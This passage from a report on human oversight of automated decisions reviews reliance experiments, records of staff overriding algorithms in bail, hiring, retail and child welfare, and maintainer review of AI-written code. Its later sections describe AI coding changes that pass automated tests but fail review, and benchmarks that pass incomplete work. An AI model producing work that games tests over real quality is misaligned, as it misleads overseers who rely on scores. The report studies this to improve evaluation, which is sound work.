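That improved accuracy overall when the first reader was wrong a quarter of the time. At the same rates, the insurer's reviewers would correct about 143 of the month's 300 errors and wrongly reverse about 500 of the 9,700 correct decisions, cutting accuracy from 97% to about 93%. Clerks would probably reverse fewer decisions if they saw the system fail less often. Still, reviewers who improve a mediocre system's results can make a good system's results worse by working the same way.

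### Trivia teams with AI teammates

Experiments can better measure how a system influences people when they give their own answer before seeing the system's. For *AI, Take the Wheel*, Gor, Sung and colleagues (2026) ran trivia tournaments in which 23 experienced players competed in 24 matches. Each team picked two AI teammates from a pool of 16. In one type of round, the team agreed on an answer, saw both AIs' answers with confidence scores and explanations, and then gave a final answer.

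The teams' first answers were right 42.8% of the time and their final answers 81.7% of the time. Someone who always knew which AI to believe would have scored 77.6%. Teams did not accept a correct AI answer in 3.9% of the cases where it could have helped them, and a wrong AI answer misled them in 1.7% of the cases where it could have. Researchers build formal measures of appropriate reliance from rates like these.

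Both figures are low partly because the players had no answer, or little confidence in one, in about half the cases, and they then took an AI's answer 96.3% of the time. Teams went wrong when they had an opinion and something supported it. If one AI agreed with a team's wrong answer, the team failed to switch to the right answer 64.5% of the time. If both AIs gave the same wrong answer, teams gave up a correct answer more than 10% of the time. The clerk who treats the system's matching figure as independent confirmation makes a similar mistake. Confidence scores did not help much, because teams that followed them were right only 52.3% of the time.

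In another type of round, an AI could answer on its own unless its team muted it. Eight of the nine teams scored more by muting than they would have with their AIs left on, but only 9% of the muting decisions came at the best moment. Teams muted too late in 73% of cases and too early in 18%. When they muted too early, it was by almost ten of the twenty questions. One AI answered "Willy Wonka" with 90% confidence when the answer was Christ, and its team immediately asked to mute it. Gor and colleagues conclude that over-reliance was more common but under-reliance was more severe.

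The AIs in these tournaments ran on older models, such as GPT-4.1, and answered between 30% and 80% of the questions correctly, so none would have passed a demanding threshold. The players also learned the right answer soon after each question, and their share of wrong final answers fell from 28% to 18% over the rounds. The insurer's clerks may wait months to learn that a payment was wrong, if they learn at all.

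### Experience and unwanted advice

People who consider themselves experts are less likely to accept sound AI advice. In *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance*, Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues (2026) gave 455 people eight personal finance decisions, and any AI advice they received was sound. They classed the 30% or so who rated their own financial skill highest as experts. Among participants who received advice on every decision, the experts switched to the AI's recommendation 38.2% of the time in the last two decisions, compared with 73.4% for everyone else.

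Some of the experts' refusals were harmless, because each decision had two good options, and when a participant had already picked one, the AI recommended the other. Nobody checked whether the self-described experts knew more. The difference therefore shows how willing people were to change their minds, not how often the experts missed a good answer.

A second group had an AI that said it would advise selectively and withheld its advice on two of the earlier decisions. Experts in this group accepted 53.3% of the later advice, and non-experts accepted 68.1%. The AI withheld advice at random, so the advice it did give was no better. Wolczynski and colleagues attribute the change to relief from the effort of repeatedly reconciling the AI's recommendation with one's own judgement.

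Reviewers may under-rely on a system for reasons that have little to do with its accuracy. An experienced clerk, for example, may discount its decisions because she is tired of disputing them, and showing her fewer might help.

Wolczynski and colleagues also summarise earlier research on professionals. Experienced radiologists were more likely to ignore correct AI advice, especially when it contradicted their first diagnosis, while novices were more likely to follow wrong advice. Professional forecasters gave algorithmic advice less weight than lay people did and were less accurate as a result. An oversight team of veterans and newcomers could therefore ignore correct advice and follow wrong advice, even though its average reliance looked reasonable.

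### When errors happen and how bad they are

A reviewer's trust also depends on which errors she has seen. Freel, Pias and colleagues (2025), in *How Misclassification Severity and Timing Influence User Trust in AI Image Classification*, showed 364 online participants an AI that classified 14 images. Some participants acted as military operators looking for security risks, and others acted as moderators of social media for children. For most participants, the AI made exactly one mistake, a false alarm that was either severe or mild and came first, last or at a random point. A comparison group saw no mistakes.

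Trust was lowest, at 2.72 out of 5, when a severe error came last, compared with 3.35 when a mild error came last. One participant wrote that the AI had made only one mistake, "but it was a really big one." Differences between individual pairs of conditions were statistically clear only in the military scenario, where a severe final error lowered trust by 0.85 points compared with no error. The combined effect of timing and severity also weakened when Freel and colleagues left out the groups that saw no errors, so it is less certain than the separate effects.

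A single error in 14 images is weak evidence about accuracy. If the insurer's system is wrong 3% of the time, about a third of clerks will see at least one error in their first 14 claims, while the others will see none and may judge the same system quite differently. Reacting to an error's severity makes more sense, because the checking rule depends partly on how much harm a missed error does, and one serious mistake shows that serious mistakes happen. Reacting to an error's timing is harder to defend when conditions have not changed, although a recent error can be the first sign that they have.

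Freel and colleagues measured trust and not reliance, so their results do not show whether anyone would have used the AI's output less.

### When reviewers check too little

Reviewers can also rely on a system so much that they miss things they would have found without it. Al-Bazzaz, Janicijevic and Strand (2024) observed this in *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence*, a study of 758 women's mammograms, half of them from women diagnosed with cancer within two years. Two radiologists read each woman's images separately, and if either flagged a problem, two radiologists discussed the case and decided whether to recall her. Six weeks later, the same group of radiologists repeated the exercise with an AI that scored each case and marked suspicious areas.

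Without the AI, the reviewers recalled 307 of the 379 women with cancer (81%). With it, they recalled 284 (75%), because they found 16 cancers they had missed before but missed 39 they had previously found. Specificity rose from 67% to 86%, which spared 71 healthy women a recall. The average reading time fell from 21 seconds to 13.

The cause seems to be the AI's threshold, which matched the specificity of an average radiologist in ordinary screening, so the AI raised few alarms. Alone, it flagged 69% of the cancers and cleared 96% of the healthy women, and the radiologists' rates moved towards its rates on both measures. After seeing its results, individual readers withdrew 168 of their own flags, 57 of them on women with cancer, and added only 6. They deferred to the AI more readily on faint signs than on clear ones.

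Whether the radiologists did worse depends on how many avoided recalls would justify one missed cancer. In ordinary screening, where about 6 women in 1,000 have cancer, the same shifts would mean about 190 fewer recalls per 1,000 women and roughly one more missed cancer per 2,700. A screening programme might accept that trade, but the radiologists did not choose it. It resulted from a threshold set for a different mix of patients. The order of the sessions also limits the finding, because the session with AI always came second and nobody repeated the reading without it.

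Together with the Sossavi experiment, this result suggests that trust is a poor guide to harm. Sossavi's readers missed cancers because they dismissed flags from an AI that flagged too much. The AI in Al-Bazzaz's experiment flagged little, and readers missed cancers when they accepted its failure to flag them. More trust in the AI would have reduced the first kind of miss and increased the second.

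Errors also become harder to find when they are rare. The images in Al-Bazzaz's study came from ordinary screening between 2010 and 2013, where the original radiologists recalled 61% of the women with cancer and cleared 98% of the healthy ones. The study's radiologists, working without AI on a set in which half the women had cancer, recalled 81% and cleared 67%. Al-Bazzaz and colleagues think that the readers gradually realised how common cancer was and became more willing to flag it. The comparison is imperfect, because the original radiologists were different people and could also see each woman's biopsy history and any symptoms she had reported. The rise in false alarms also suggests that the study's readers were more suspicious, not necessarily more attentive.

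A drop in detection like the one between the two groups of radiologists could cancel out the insurer's gain from a more accurate system. Suppose the system is wrong 3% of the time and the clerks find 70% of its errors, so that 90 of the month's 300 errors get through. If the system's error rate then fell to 2% and the clerks, now seeing fewer errors, found 53% of them, which is the same proportional drop, about 94 of 200 errors would get through. Customers would receive about as many wrong decisions as before, even though the system made a third fewer errors. Each check would also be less useful, because the clerks would be less likely to encounter an error and less likely to notice it when they did.

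People can lean towards a system's advice even when it is worthless. In *Examining human reliance on artificial intelligence in decision making*, Pearson, Dror and colleagues asked 295 online participants to judge whether 80 faces were real or computer-generated. Each face came with guidance that was supposedly from an AI or from people and was right exactly half the time. Someone who ignored the guidance would have agreed with it on about 40 faces. On average, participants agreed with it on 48.4 faces when they thought it came from an AI and 46.9 when they thought it came from people, a difference that could easily be chance.

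Among participants given AI guidance, those with more positive attitudes toward AI were worse at telling real faces from synthetic ones. Trust in other people had no such effect among those given human guidance. Participants followed the guidance more often when it was right, so they were not simply credulous.

Older research points the same way. Pearson and colleagues report that people who supervise automated systems tend to lose track of the situation and then fail to step in. They also report that fingerprint examiners working from a computer's ranked list of candidates accept too many false matches at the top and miss true ones further down. Freel and colleagues cite an experiment in which participants kept relying on an automated engine monitor after a simulated catastrophic failure. Dietvorst's participants did the opposite after seeing much smaller errors, so a visible failure does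 not reliably make people cautious.

### What these experiments cannot tell an organisation about its own team

Most of the experiments were short. Wolczynski's lasted about 15 minutes and Gor's sessions about two hours, while the insurer's clerks have worked with their system for months. The trivia players became better at choosing between AIs as they went on, but Wolczynski's self-described experts accepted less and less advice. Gor and colleagues say they cannot tell whether longer use would make people overconfident in AI or better at judging it.

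Cancer was also far more common in Sossavi's study than in ordinary screening, affecting about 39% of the women compared with about 0.6%. Sossavi and colleagues warn that this may have made readers more vigilant, so the share of errors they corrected should not be used to predict results in a real programme. The comparisons between AI and human first readers are more reliable, because both groups of cases contained the same proportion of cancers. Similarly, an insurer that tested its clerks on a batch with one wrong claim in five would probably overestimate the share of errors they find on an ordinary day.

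The number of reviewers matters as much as the number of cases. Sossavi's 1,760 readings came from four second readers, and Al-Bazzaz's study used three radiologists. Studies this small can't show how widely reviewers differ, and Sossavi and colleagues say theirs was too small to test whether experience changed the effect of the AI. The online experiments had many more participants, but they had no professional skill at the task and no colleagues to consult.

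No one in these experiments had to explain a missed error to a customer, a regulator or a manager. Participants could lose a bonus of a few dollars or a trivia match, and the radiologists were rereading old images of women whose outcomes were already settled. A clerk who reopens claims because she fears an inquiry might behave quite differently in a laboratory without that risk.

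## Outcome records from workplaces where staff overrule algorithms

Reviewers in an experiment risk very little, but a judge who overrules a risk score may jail someone needlessly or release someone who commits a crime. Workplace records can sometimes show whether overrides made results better or worse, and researchers have tried to measure this in hiring, retail, bail and child welfare. Most of their studies cover scoring and stocking tools older than today's AI systems, though some newer field research exists.

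### Outcomes that nobody sees

A bail judge decides whether a defendant goes home before trial or waits in jail. Court records can show whether a released defendant missed court or committed a crime. But if the judge detains someone whom a risk-scoring algorithm would have released, nobody will ever know whether that person would have done either.

Suppose a judge releases 80 of 100 defendants, and 12 of them miss court or commit a new offence. The algorithm would also have released 80, but 10 of them would have been people the judge detained. Of the 70 people both would release, 10 missed court or committed a new offence. The algorithm's total would be between 10 and 20, depending on what the 10 detained people would have done if released, so it is impossible to tell from the records whether the judge did better or worse than the algorithm would have.

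The insurer has a similar problem. If a clerk refuses a claim that the system approved, her decision will look right unless the customer appeals. If she pays a claim that the system refused as fraudulent, the payment will look right unless somebody investigates.

Comparing similar cases does not fully solve this, because reviewers may know things that the records leave out, which economists call private information. A clerk who has spoken to the customer may have good reason to treat two claims differently even if their files look identical. Reviewers may also overrule a system because they want a different balance of risks. A strict judge will usually have less crime among the people she releases than a lenient one, even if she is no better at predicting who will offend.

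### Hiring managers who overruled a job test

In *Discretion in Hiring* (2015), Hoffman, Kahn and Li studied 15 firms that hired for the same kind of low-skilled service work, similar to data entry or call-centre jobs. A testing company scored each applicant green, yellow or red, but managers could still hire anyone. Retention mattered to the firms because half of the workers left within about 99 days and the first several weeks were paid training. Workers hired after a location introduced the test stayed about 25% longer, so the scores contained useful information.

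Hoffman and colleagues counted an exception whenever a manager hired an applicant the test rated yellow while a green one went unhired, or a red applicant while a yellow or green one did. They divided each manager's exceptions by the largest number possible, given the applicants and the jobs to fill. The average was 22%. If managers made exceptions only when they knew something the test did not measure, those who made more exceptions should have made better hires.

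In a study of 445 managers and 91,000 hires, managers whose rate of overruling a hiring algorithm was one standard deviation higher hired people who stayed about 6% less time, even compared with managers at the same location who had similar applicants. Output per hour, available for about a quarter of hires, gave no sign that these managers were accepting shorter stays in exchange for higher productivity.

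To work around the unseen outcomes, Hoffman and colleagues studied applicants whom a manager passed over but the firm hired in a later month. Passed-over applicants rated green stayed in the job about 14% longer than the reds hired ahead of them, and passed-over yellows stayed about 12% longer than the reds hired ahead of them. Greens stayed only 4% longer than the yellows hired ahead of them, a difference that could be due to chance. The comparison leaves out applicants the firm never hired.

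The records also did not include job offers, so a manager who hired a yellow applicant because every green one had turned the job down would appear to have made an exception. The result held in groups with at least as many green applicants as jobs, where this is less likely. Even so, the study does not show that every exception was a mistake, and a firm that banned exceptions might lose some good hires.

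### Merchants who overruled stocking decisions

A retailer can see the results of both following and overruling an algorithm by trying each in different stores. Kesavan and Kushwaha (2020), in *Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants' Discretionary Power*, worked with a car-parts chain whose software flagged products for removal from particular stores. The merchants who managed the products could overrule the software and keep them on the shelves. For each of 4,397 products, the chain followed the software in a randomly chosen 15% of stores and the merchants in the rest.

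The merchants' overrides reduced profitability by 5.77% overall. They raised profits on products in the growth stage but lowered them on mature and declining products. A likely reason is that software has little sales history for a newer product, so a merchant's knowledge of the market adds more. Letting merchants overrule the software only on growing products would probably have done better than full discretion or none.

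Merchants may also do better when they correct an algorithm's inputs. *Profit Implications of Judgmental Adjustments to Forecast Inputs* (Kesavan, Kushwaha and Steele, 2025) reports another large experiment at a spare-parts chain, where merchants could adjust the sales forecasts that fed an inventory algorithm. Their adjustments raised profits by 4.92% over the algorithm alone. The two experiments tested different decisions, so the contrast does not prove that changing an input is better than changing a final decision. The second experiment also showed that a more accurate forecast need not mean more profit, so judging overrides by accuracy alone can mislead an organisation.

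*Forecast value added in demand planning* combined about 147,000 forecasts from six studies and found that people's adjustments typically improved accuracy for just over half of products. Upward adjustments were more likely to make forecasts worse, while downward ones typically helped, particularly large ones.

### Judges who departed from risk scores

Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, studied bail decisions by 62 judges in 37,855 cases in a large mid-Atlantic US city between October 2016 and March 2020. An algorithm gave each defendant risk scores and recommended release or detention. Judges overrode 18% of its recommendations overall, including 12% of those to release and 54% of those to detain.

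The court's rota assigned judges more or less at random among cases from the same shift, so a strict judge and a lenient one saw similar defendants. The lenient judge's cases therefore help to show what would have happened to people whom the strict judge detained. The researchers used this in three steps:

1. They chose a cut-off score and took all defendants at or below it. For each judge, they worked out the share of this group she released and the share of those released who missed court or faced a new arrest, which they called misconduct.
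2. They drew a trend line through the judges' results and extended it to a release rate of 100%. This estimated the misconduct rate if the algorithm had released everyone at or below the cut-off.
3. They repeated this for many cut-offs, then compared each judge with the algorithm at her own release rate. A judge who was stricter than the algorithm but ranked defendants in the same order would come out level with it.

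Judges' overrides of the algorithm raised the misconduct rate by an average of 2.4 percentage points. An estimated 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm, and 69% did worse than they would have by releasing people at random. Judges released 83% of defendants, and 15.9% of those released committed misconduct. If judges had released everyone, the rate would have been about 14.7%, so on average they were slightly worse than chance at choosing whom to release.

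About 10% of judges did better than the algorithm, and the differences between judges lasted. If a judge's predicted misconduct rate was one point worse than the algorithm's in the first half of her cases, it was on average 0.69 points worse in the second half. A policy based only on the average would have taken discretion away from every judge, including those who used it well.

The exact shares are less certain than the general pattern. The 69% could be off by about 28 points either way, and the 90% by about 12. The method also assumes that judges want only to prevent misconduct, the sole aim the law allows them. Counting only violent offences, or weighting offences by their social cost, gave similar results. Without the random assignment, the data would have been consistent with anywhere from 0% to 98% of judges doing worse than the algorithm.

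Judges in this setting had little chance to add anything. They usually decided from a written report before a hearing that lasted less than five minutes, and they typically asked the defendant no questions. An insurance clerk who can phone a customer or ask for a photograph may have more to contribute.

### Call workers who caught faulty scores

The record on overrides is better at the child-welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where workers decide which reports of possible abuse or neglect to investigate. In August 2016 the county gave them a tool that scored each report from 1 to 20, using public records. For the highest-risk reports, the screen marked an investigation as mandatory, and workers needed a supervisor's approval to decline one.

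The county later discovered that a fault had been feeding wrong data into the tool, often zeros in place of a family's real history. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) recalculated the scores workers should have seen. This let them compare decisions on reports that had shown similar scores, only some of which were correct. Their data covered 11,802 reports from 2015 to 2017.

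Workers often noticed when a score was too low. Among reports with a displayed score between 11 and 15, they investigated almost 60% of those that should have scored higher and about 30% of the others. After the investigations, social workers opened a case for more than half of the underestimated reports and for 15% of the others. The workers had apparently found families who needed help even though the tool had rated them as lower risk.

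Workers were worse at noticing scores that were too high. They investigated 66% of all reports marked mandatory, and 57% of those marked mandatory because of the fault. Below the highest band of scores, they treated overestimated reports much like correctly scored ones. Some wrongly marked reports may have deserved an investigation anyway, since workers investigated about 45% of all reports.

The workers relied on the tool but still overruled it when it was wrong. The investigation rate for reports whose correct scores met the mandatory standard rose from 58% before the tool arrived to 71% afterwards.

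De-Arteaga and colleagues think it helped that workers could still open the original records, which contained the correct data, and had learned to read them before the tool existed. Staff who joined later might not do as well. The errors were also unusual because a worker could spot them in the file, for example by seeing that a family had a long history. A bail judge has no file that shows which low-risk defendant will miss court. Reviewers are therefore likely to be better at catching wrong inputs than at improving on a sound prediction.

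### Field studies of newer systems

Zhao, Han and colleagues (2026), in *A Simple Solution to Improving Human Supervision of Algorithms*, tested override rules at a Chinese company with more than 59,000 smart vending machines, where an AI system decides how much to restock. They randomly assigned 553 workers to three groups: one could not override the system, one could override it freely, and one could reduce the quantity of at most two products per machine.

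Unlimited overrides cut inventory by 1.95% but also sales by 1.19%. With the limit, inventory fell by 1.28% without a loss of sales, because workers chose better products to override. The gains were largest for experienced workers and for products in their growth stage, when the car-parts merchants also outperformed their software.

The insurer could copy this by limiting how many decisions each clerk may reverse in a month, so that clerks save their reversals for the cases they are surest about. But an empty vending machine slot costs little, and a limit that stopped a clerk from correcting a wrongly refused fire claim would be a bad rule. The limit would make more sense for small payments, with no limit on correcting serious errors.

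Staff who supervise a language model face a different problem, because they may step in too late. In *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) studied 647 customer service workers and 680,676 chats at the Chinese online retailer Alibaba in August 2024. Alibaba randomly chose some workers to supervise an AI agent that handled standard enquiries, which made up less than 10% of chats. These workers could take over a chat, and a monitoring program passed chats to them when it detected a problem.

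Alibaba's AI agent shortened chats and had little effect on how often customers came back with the same issue, but customers gave it substantially lower ratings. Workers who took over because the agent could not solve a problem kept quality up. They were less successful when the program alerted them that a customer was already upset, and they put less effort into those chats, sending fewer messages and offering fewer solutions. Alibaba paid workers for the AI's chats by volume, while pay for other chats also depended on quality, so workers gained little by improving an AI chat that was going badly.

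Workers who took over chats on their own initiative tended to do so earlier and with better results. But they chose which chats to take over, so those chats may also have been easier to rescue. An insurer that shows clerks only the claims the system gets stuck on might lose some early corrections.

Overrides can also serve aims that a company does not measure. Schmitt, Fahse and Grisold (2025), in *When We Know More than AI Can Tell*, analysed almost a million forecasting decisions at a bakery chain in Central Europe and interviewed its staff. Bakers overruled the AI's forecasts using sensory and local information that it did not have, and sometimes for reasons of craft unrelated to economic efficiency. A manager who scored bakers only on waste and sales would count some of those decisions as errors, even if the bakery also valued craft.

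### What separates useful overrides from harmful ones

Information that the algorithm lacks is useful only if it predicts the outcome. In the bail study, the better and worse judges overrode the algorithm at similar rates and for defendants who looked similar in the algorithm's data. To find the difference between the groups, Angelova and colleagues built a model that predicted each group's decisions from those data. The better judges outperformed the model of their own decisions, which suggests that they were adding useful information, while the worse judges did worse than theirs.

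In a survey, the better judges said they gave more weight to mental health, drug use and money problems, while the worse judges gave more weight to demographic factors such as race. The worse judges also reacted to events unrelated to the defendant in front of them. After hearing the case of someone arrested for a serious violent crime while on release, they released 5.6 percentage points fewer defendants over their next four shifts. The better judges' release rate hardly changed. Like the participants in the experiments on algorithm aversion, the worse judges gave too much weight to a vivid failure. *Man and machine*, a 2026 review of AI in the courts, treats the evidence on why some judges did better as only suggestive because the sample of 62 judges is small.

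Poor feedback may explain why staff keep making bad overrides. The hiring managers generally did not supervise the people they hired, and when a released defendant is arrested again, the judge who hears about it is usually not the one who released him. Hoffman and colleagues suggest giving managers more information about how their hires turned out, but none of these studies tested whether feedback improves overrides. The insurer's clerks rarely find out what happened to the claims they reversed, and could easily be repeating the same mistakes every month.

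An override rate is a poor measure of an individual's skill. Hiring managers who overruled the test more often got worse results, but judges who overruled the algorithm more often were no better or worse than other judges. Years of experience did not predict a judge's skill either. The only background that did was police work, and former police officers were less likely to be among the better judges. A manager who ranks clerks by how often they reverse the system, or by how long they have worked there, may restrict the wrong people.

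Pressure can change how often people override an algorithm without improving their decisions. *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2024) found that judges facing re-election followed recommendations to detain high-risk defendants much more often just before the vote. The judges returned to their usual behaviour soon afterwards, and defendants' misconduct rates barely changed. If the insurer's managers started watching reversals closely, they might see fewer of them and wrongly conclude that the clerks' judgement had improved.

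### What an organisation needs to record

The insurer could run similar analyses on its own overrides, but only if, from the start, it recorded more than the final decisions.

| What to record | Why it matters |
|---|---|
| The system's original decision, its stated confidence and the software version | Later corrections would otherwise hide the system's errors |
| Every claim that a clerk opens, including those she leaves unchanged | Reversals alone show neither the cost of checking nor the errors she missed |
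| Which clerk handled the claim and how it reached her | Clerks are comparable only if they receive similar claims |
| Her reason for a reversal, and any facts the system did not have | Managers can then see which kinds of private information help |
| Appeals, complaints, fraud findings and repayments, for all claims | Outcomes are needed for accepted decisions as well as reversed ones |

The insurer should also assign claims to clerks at random within each claim type. If the most experienced clerk gets all the difficult claims, her results will look worse than a beginner's. Random assignment costs little, and the bail researchers could not have compared judges without it.

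Records still cannot show what would have happened under the option not chosen. For small payments, the insurer could do what the car-parts chain did and let the system's decision stand in a random share of the cases that clerks wanted to reverse. It should not do this with a claim for a burnt-down house, but an auditor could decide that claim afresh without knowing which answer came from the clerk and which from the system. Seeded errors also avoid the problem, because the insurer knows the right answer in advance.

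Judging individual clerks takes many cases. When a clerk reverses a decision to pay or refuse a claim, she either corrects an error or creates one. If both kinds of error are equally bad, she helps when more than half of her reversals are right. If auditors review 50 of her reversals and agree with 30, her true success rate could be anywhere from about 46% to 74%, so she may or may not be helping. If they review 400 and agree with 240, the range is about 55% to 65%, and she almost certainly is. The bail study left out judges with fewer than 100 cases, and its estimates for most individuals were still unreliable. An insurer whose clerks each make only a few reversals a month would learn more by first pooling the reversals by claim type, as the retail experiments did with products.

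## Expert review of AI work that passed the automated test

Override records mix reviewers' mistakes with sound objections to things the audit never scored. A more direct way to check whether an automated measure leaves something out is to take work that passed it, hide who produced the work, and ask experienced reviewers whether they would accept it.

Software offers the best evidence of this kind because programmers already put the same work through both automated tests and expert review. To change a shared project, a programmer submits a **pull request**, a proposed change with a description. Automated tests run on it, and then a **maintainer**, someone responsible for the project, either merges it into the code or asks for changes.

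### Maintainers' verdicts on code that passed its tests

SWE-bench Verified, long a standard test of AI coding, contains 500 real problems from 12 open-source projects. According to the research group Epoch AI, the AI receives a description of the problem and the code from before it was fixed, and writes a change. An automated grader then runs the tests that the change should make pass, and others that passed before and should still pass.

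METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, asked whether maintainers would merge the changes the grader had passed. It recruited four active maintainers from three of the projects (scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest) and gave them 296 changes written by five AI models for 95 problems. The maintainers accepted each change or asked for revisions, gave their main reason for any rejection, and estimated how close each change was to being mergeable.

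METR told the reviewers that people had written some of the changes, but not which ones. It acknowledges that reviewers may sometimes have guessed, either from an AI's habits or because they remembered the original fix. It also asked them to ignore missing tests, which favoured the AI.

Reviewers turn down human work too, so METR mixed in 47 human-written changes that the projects had already merged. The maintainers accepted only 68% of them. METR divided each AI model's acceptance rate by that figure, so a model with a 34% acceptance rate would score 50%.

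On that scale, the maintainers' acceptance rate was on average 24 percentage points below the grader's pass rate. They would have turned down roughly half of the changes that passed the tests. The gap was 35 points before the adjustment, so comparing the AI with human work removed about a third of it. The human baseline comes from only 47 changes, so the true human rate could be anywhere from about 54% to 80%, which would put the gap between about 16 and 29 points. A gap remains across that range, but its size depends on how strict these maintainers are with all contributors.

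It also varied by project, from 18 points for scikit-learn to 43 for pytest. One person reviewed all the pytest changes, so a strict project and a strict maintainer would look the same in the data.

The maintainers' reasons fell into three main groups. Some changes were badly written or ignored the project's conventions, some broke other code, and some did not solve the problem. The tests were not designed to measure the first. The other two are correctness failures that the tests should have caught but didn't, so part of the maintainers' review made up for gaps in the tests.

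A rising test score can also leave reviewers with as much work as before. Between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude 4 Opus, the share of changes that maintainers accepted hardly moved, because many of the newer model's changes passed the tests but failed on quality instead. A manager watching the test score would have seen clear progress even though maintainers would have been sending back nearly as many changes.

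METR does not conclude that AI cannot write mergeable code, because each model had one attempt and no feedback, whereas human programmers usually revise their work after a first review. METR thinks better prompting could fix many of the faults. The newest model in the study, Claude Sonnet 4.5, is also more than a year old. The study is a better guide to how test results differ from reviewers' judgments than to how good AI is now. METR adds that this difference makes it slightly less surprising that AI slowed developers down in its earlier study.

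The insurer could use the human baseline by giving clerks a mix of decisions from the system and from experienced colleagues, all approved by the auditors, without saying which were which. If clerks changed 10% of the system's decisions and 9% of their colleagues', the system would not be the main cause of the reopening.

### What reviewers want besides correct code

METR's maintainers saw only the code and a description. In ordinary work, a reviewer also has to consider who will answer questions about a change and who will fix it later. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 239 software practitioners in 31 countries about how they decide whether an AI-written pull request is worth their time.

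Most answers did not depend on whether an AI had written the code. Respondents wanted a change of limited scope, a reason for it that fitted the project, evidence beyond the automated tests, a contributor who replied to comments, and a named person to maintain the code after it was merged. They were more likely to postpone, reassign or reject a request that lacked these. Rahman and colleagues call the missing material "reviewability debt", because the reviewer has to supply it.

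They distinguish how easy a change is to review from whether it is correct. A correct change can be hard to review if nobody explains it, and an unfinished one can be easy to review if its author says what is missing. A higher test score would therefore do little for a reviewer who objects that nobody owns the change.

The survey records only what people say they do, but some evidence from behaviour supports it. Rahman and colleagues cite an analysis by Zhong and others of 278,790 review conversations, in which people did 11.8% more rounds of review on AI-written code than on human-written code. They also cite Hora and Robbes, who found AI policies in 118 of the 1,000 most popular GitHub projects. Of those policies, 78% allowed AI help and 74% required a person's involvement.

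A claims clerk may also need explanations from a system she considers accurate. If the system correctly refuses a claim but the file does not name the policy clause, the clerk who has to explain the refusal by phone will reopen the file to work out which clause applies. The insurer could easily test this by attaching the clause and the main evidence to every decision for a month. If clerks reopened fewer files while accuracy stayed the same, they had been missing explanations rather than more accuracy figures.

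### Tests that reject correct work

Sometimes a reviewer's verdict differs from the test result because the test is wrong. Epoch AI estimated that only 5–10% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified were flawed. OpenAI later audited the benchmark and found tests that rejected correct solutions, as well as signs that some of the problems had been in models' training data. It concluded that the scores were no longer a useful measure of coding ability and recommended a successor, SWE-bench Pro.

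The successor had similar faults. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes how an automated filter flagged 286 of the 731 public problems as suspicious. AI agents then investigated each one, and a researcher made the final judgement that 200 were broken, or 27.4% of the public set. Separately, five experienced engineers reviewed each suspicious problem, and their reviews put the number at 249, or 34.1%. OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the problems were broken and withdrew its recommendation.

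Some tests failed correct work because they required details that the instructions never mentioned. Others checked too little and passed incomplete work. The best models' pass rate on the benchmark had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If about 30% of the problems were broken, a model scoring 80% must have passed at least a third of the broken ones, even if it solved every sound one, and those passes are poor evidence of skill.

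METR had looked for correct work that the older benchmark rejected and found much less of it. The maintainers reviewed 27 problems where an AI's change had failed the tests, and thought the tests had wrongly rejected a valid change in only one. But the sample was small, and METR had not picked it at random.

### Grading on whether a maintainer would merge

Cognition, which sells the coding agent Devin, built a benchmark around the maintainer's decision whether to merge code. Lu, Pan and colleagues (2026) report in *Introducing FrontierCode* that more than 20 maintainers wrote tasks from their own projects, spending over 40 hours on each. For every task, the maintainer listed blockers, which are faults that would stop a merge, and lesser faults that would only lower the score. A solution with any blocker scores zero. Otherwise, its score is the weighted total of the criteria it meets.

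The table gives some of the checks, with what might be an equivalent for the insurer.

| What the maintainer cares about | How FrontierCode checks it | Possible equivalent for insurance claims |
|---|---|---|
| The change works | Runs tests, which an AI may adapt to a valid but unexpected solution | The payment matches the policy |
| The AI's own tests are useful | Runs them on the old, faulty code, where they should fail | The system's fraud check flags a known fraud |
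| The change touches only what it must | Limits the files and lines it may alter | The system leaves unrelated parts of the claim alone |
| The code suits the project | An AI grades it against the maintainer's written criterion | The refusal letter gives a reason the customer could challenge |

A maintainer can reject code even when its output is correct. One task asked for a single function through which a program would print all its warnings. Claude Opus 4.8 used the function for the first line of a long warning and printed the other lines directly. The output was the same as if every line had gone through the function, but if someone later changed where the function sends warnings, only the first line would go to the new place. The maintainer had made this flaw grounds for rejecting the code, which would have passed an ordinary test of its output.

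Cognition also tried to catch grading errors before publishing any scores. Each task's author wrote a deliberately lazy or wrong solution to see whether it would pass, and a valid but unusual one to see whether it would fail. Lu and colleagues report, from their own analysis, a false positive rate 81% lower than SWE-bench Pro's.

Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* came out in October 2026, with larger tasks and 43% more blockers than the first version. Some of these test thoroughness, such as whether an AI that fixes a bug in one place also fixes it elsewhere. Claude Opus 5.5 had the best score at launch, 45.5%, down from 54.6% on the previous version. Weaker models' scores fell much further. The gap between the best and worst of the eight models Cognition compared grew from about 11 points to 28, so the older version had made them look more alike than they were.

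In November Claude Fable 5.2 reached 49.1%, the highest score in the comparison that Anthropic published with *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). The share of its changes that a maintainer would accept is at least 49.1% and probably higher, because solutions that clear every blocker can still lose marks for lesser faults.

Even so, the strongest models fail a good deal of this work, though they score close to the maximum on older coding tests. Maintainers therefore have a sound reason to keep reading every AI change closely, at least on tasks of this size. The benchmark has limits, since an AI grades some of the criteria, and Cognition keeps the tasks private to stop models training on them, which also makes them harder for outsiders to inspect. Cognition does not rely on scores when it chooses a model. Silas Alberti, one of FrontierCode's creators, says "we trust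 no eval" in Anthropic's *Working at the frontier*, and Cognition has its best engineers use each new model for a day of real work.

### The ceiling set by reviewers' disagreement

Reviewers' disagreements with each other limit how consistently any system can satisfy them. METR's maintainers accepted 68% of the human changes that their projects had already merged, so the original programmers would have failed a 95% acceptance requirement. The maintainers rated about 85% of the human changes as at least 80% of the way to being mergeable, which suggests that they disagreed mostly about finishing touches and that the yes-or-no question made the disagreement look larger.

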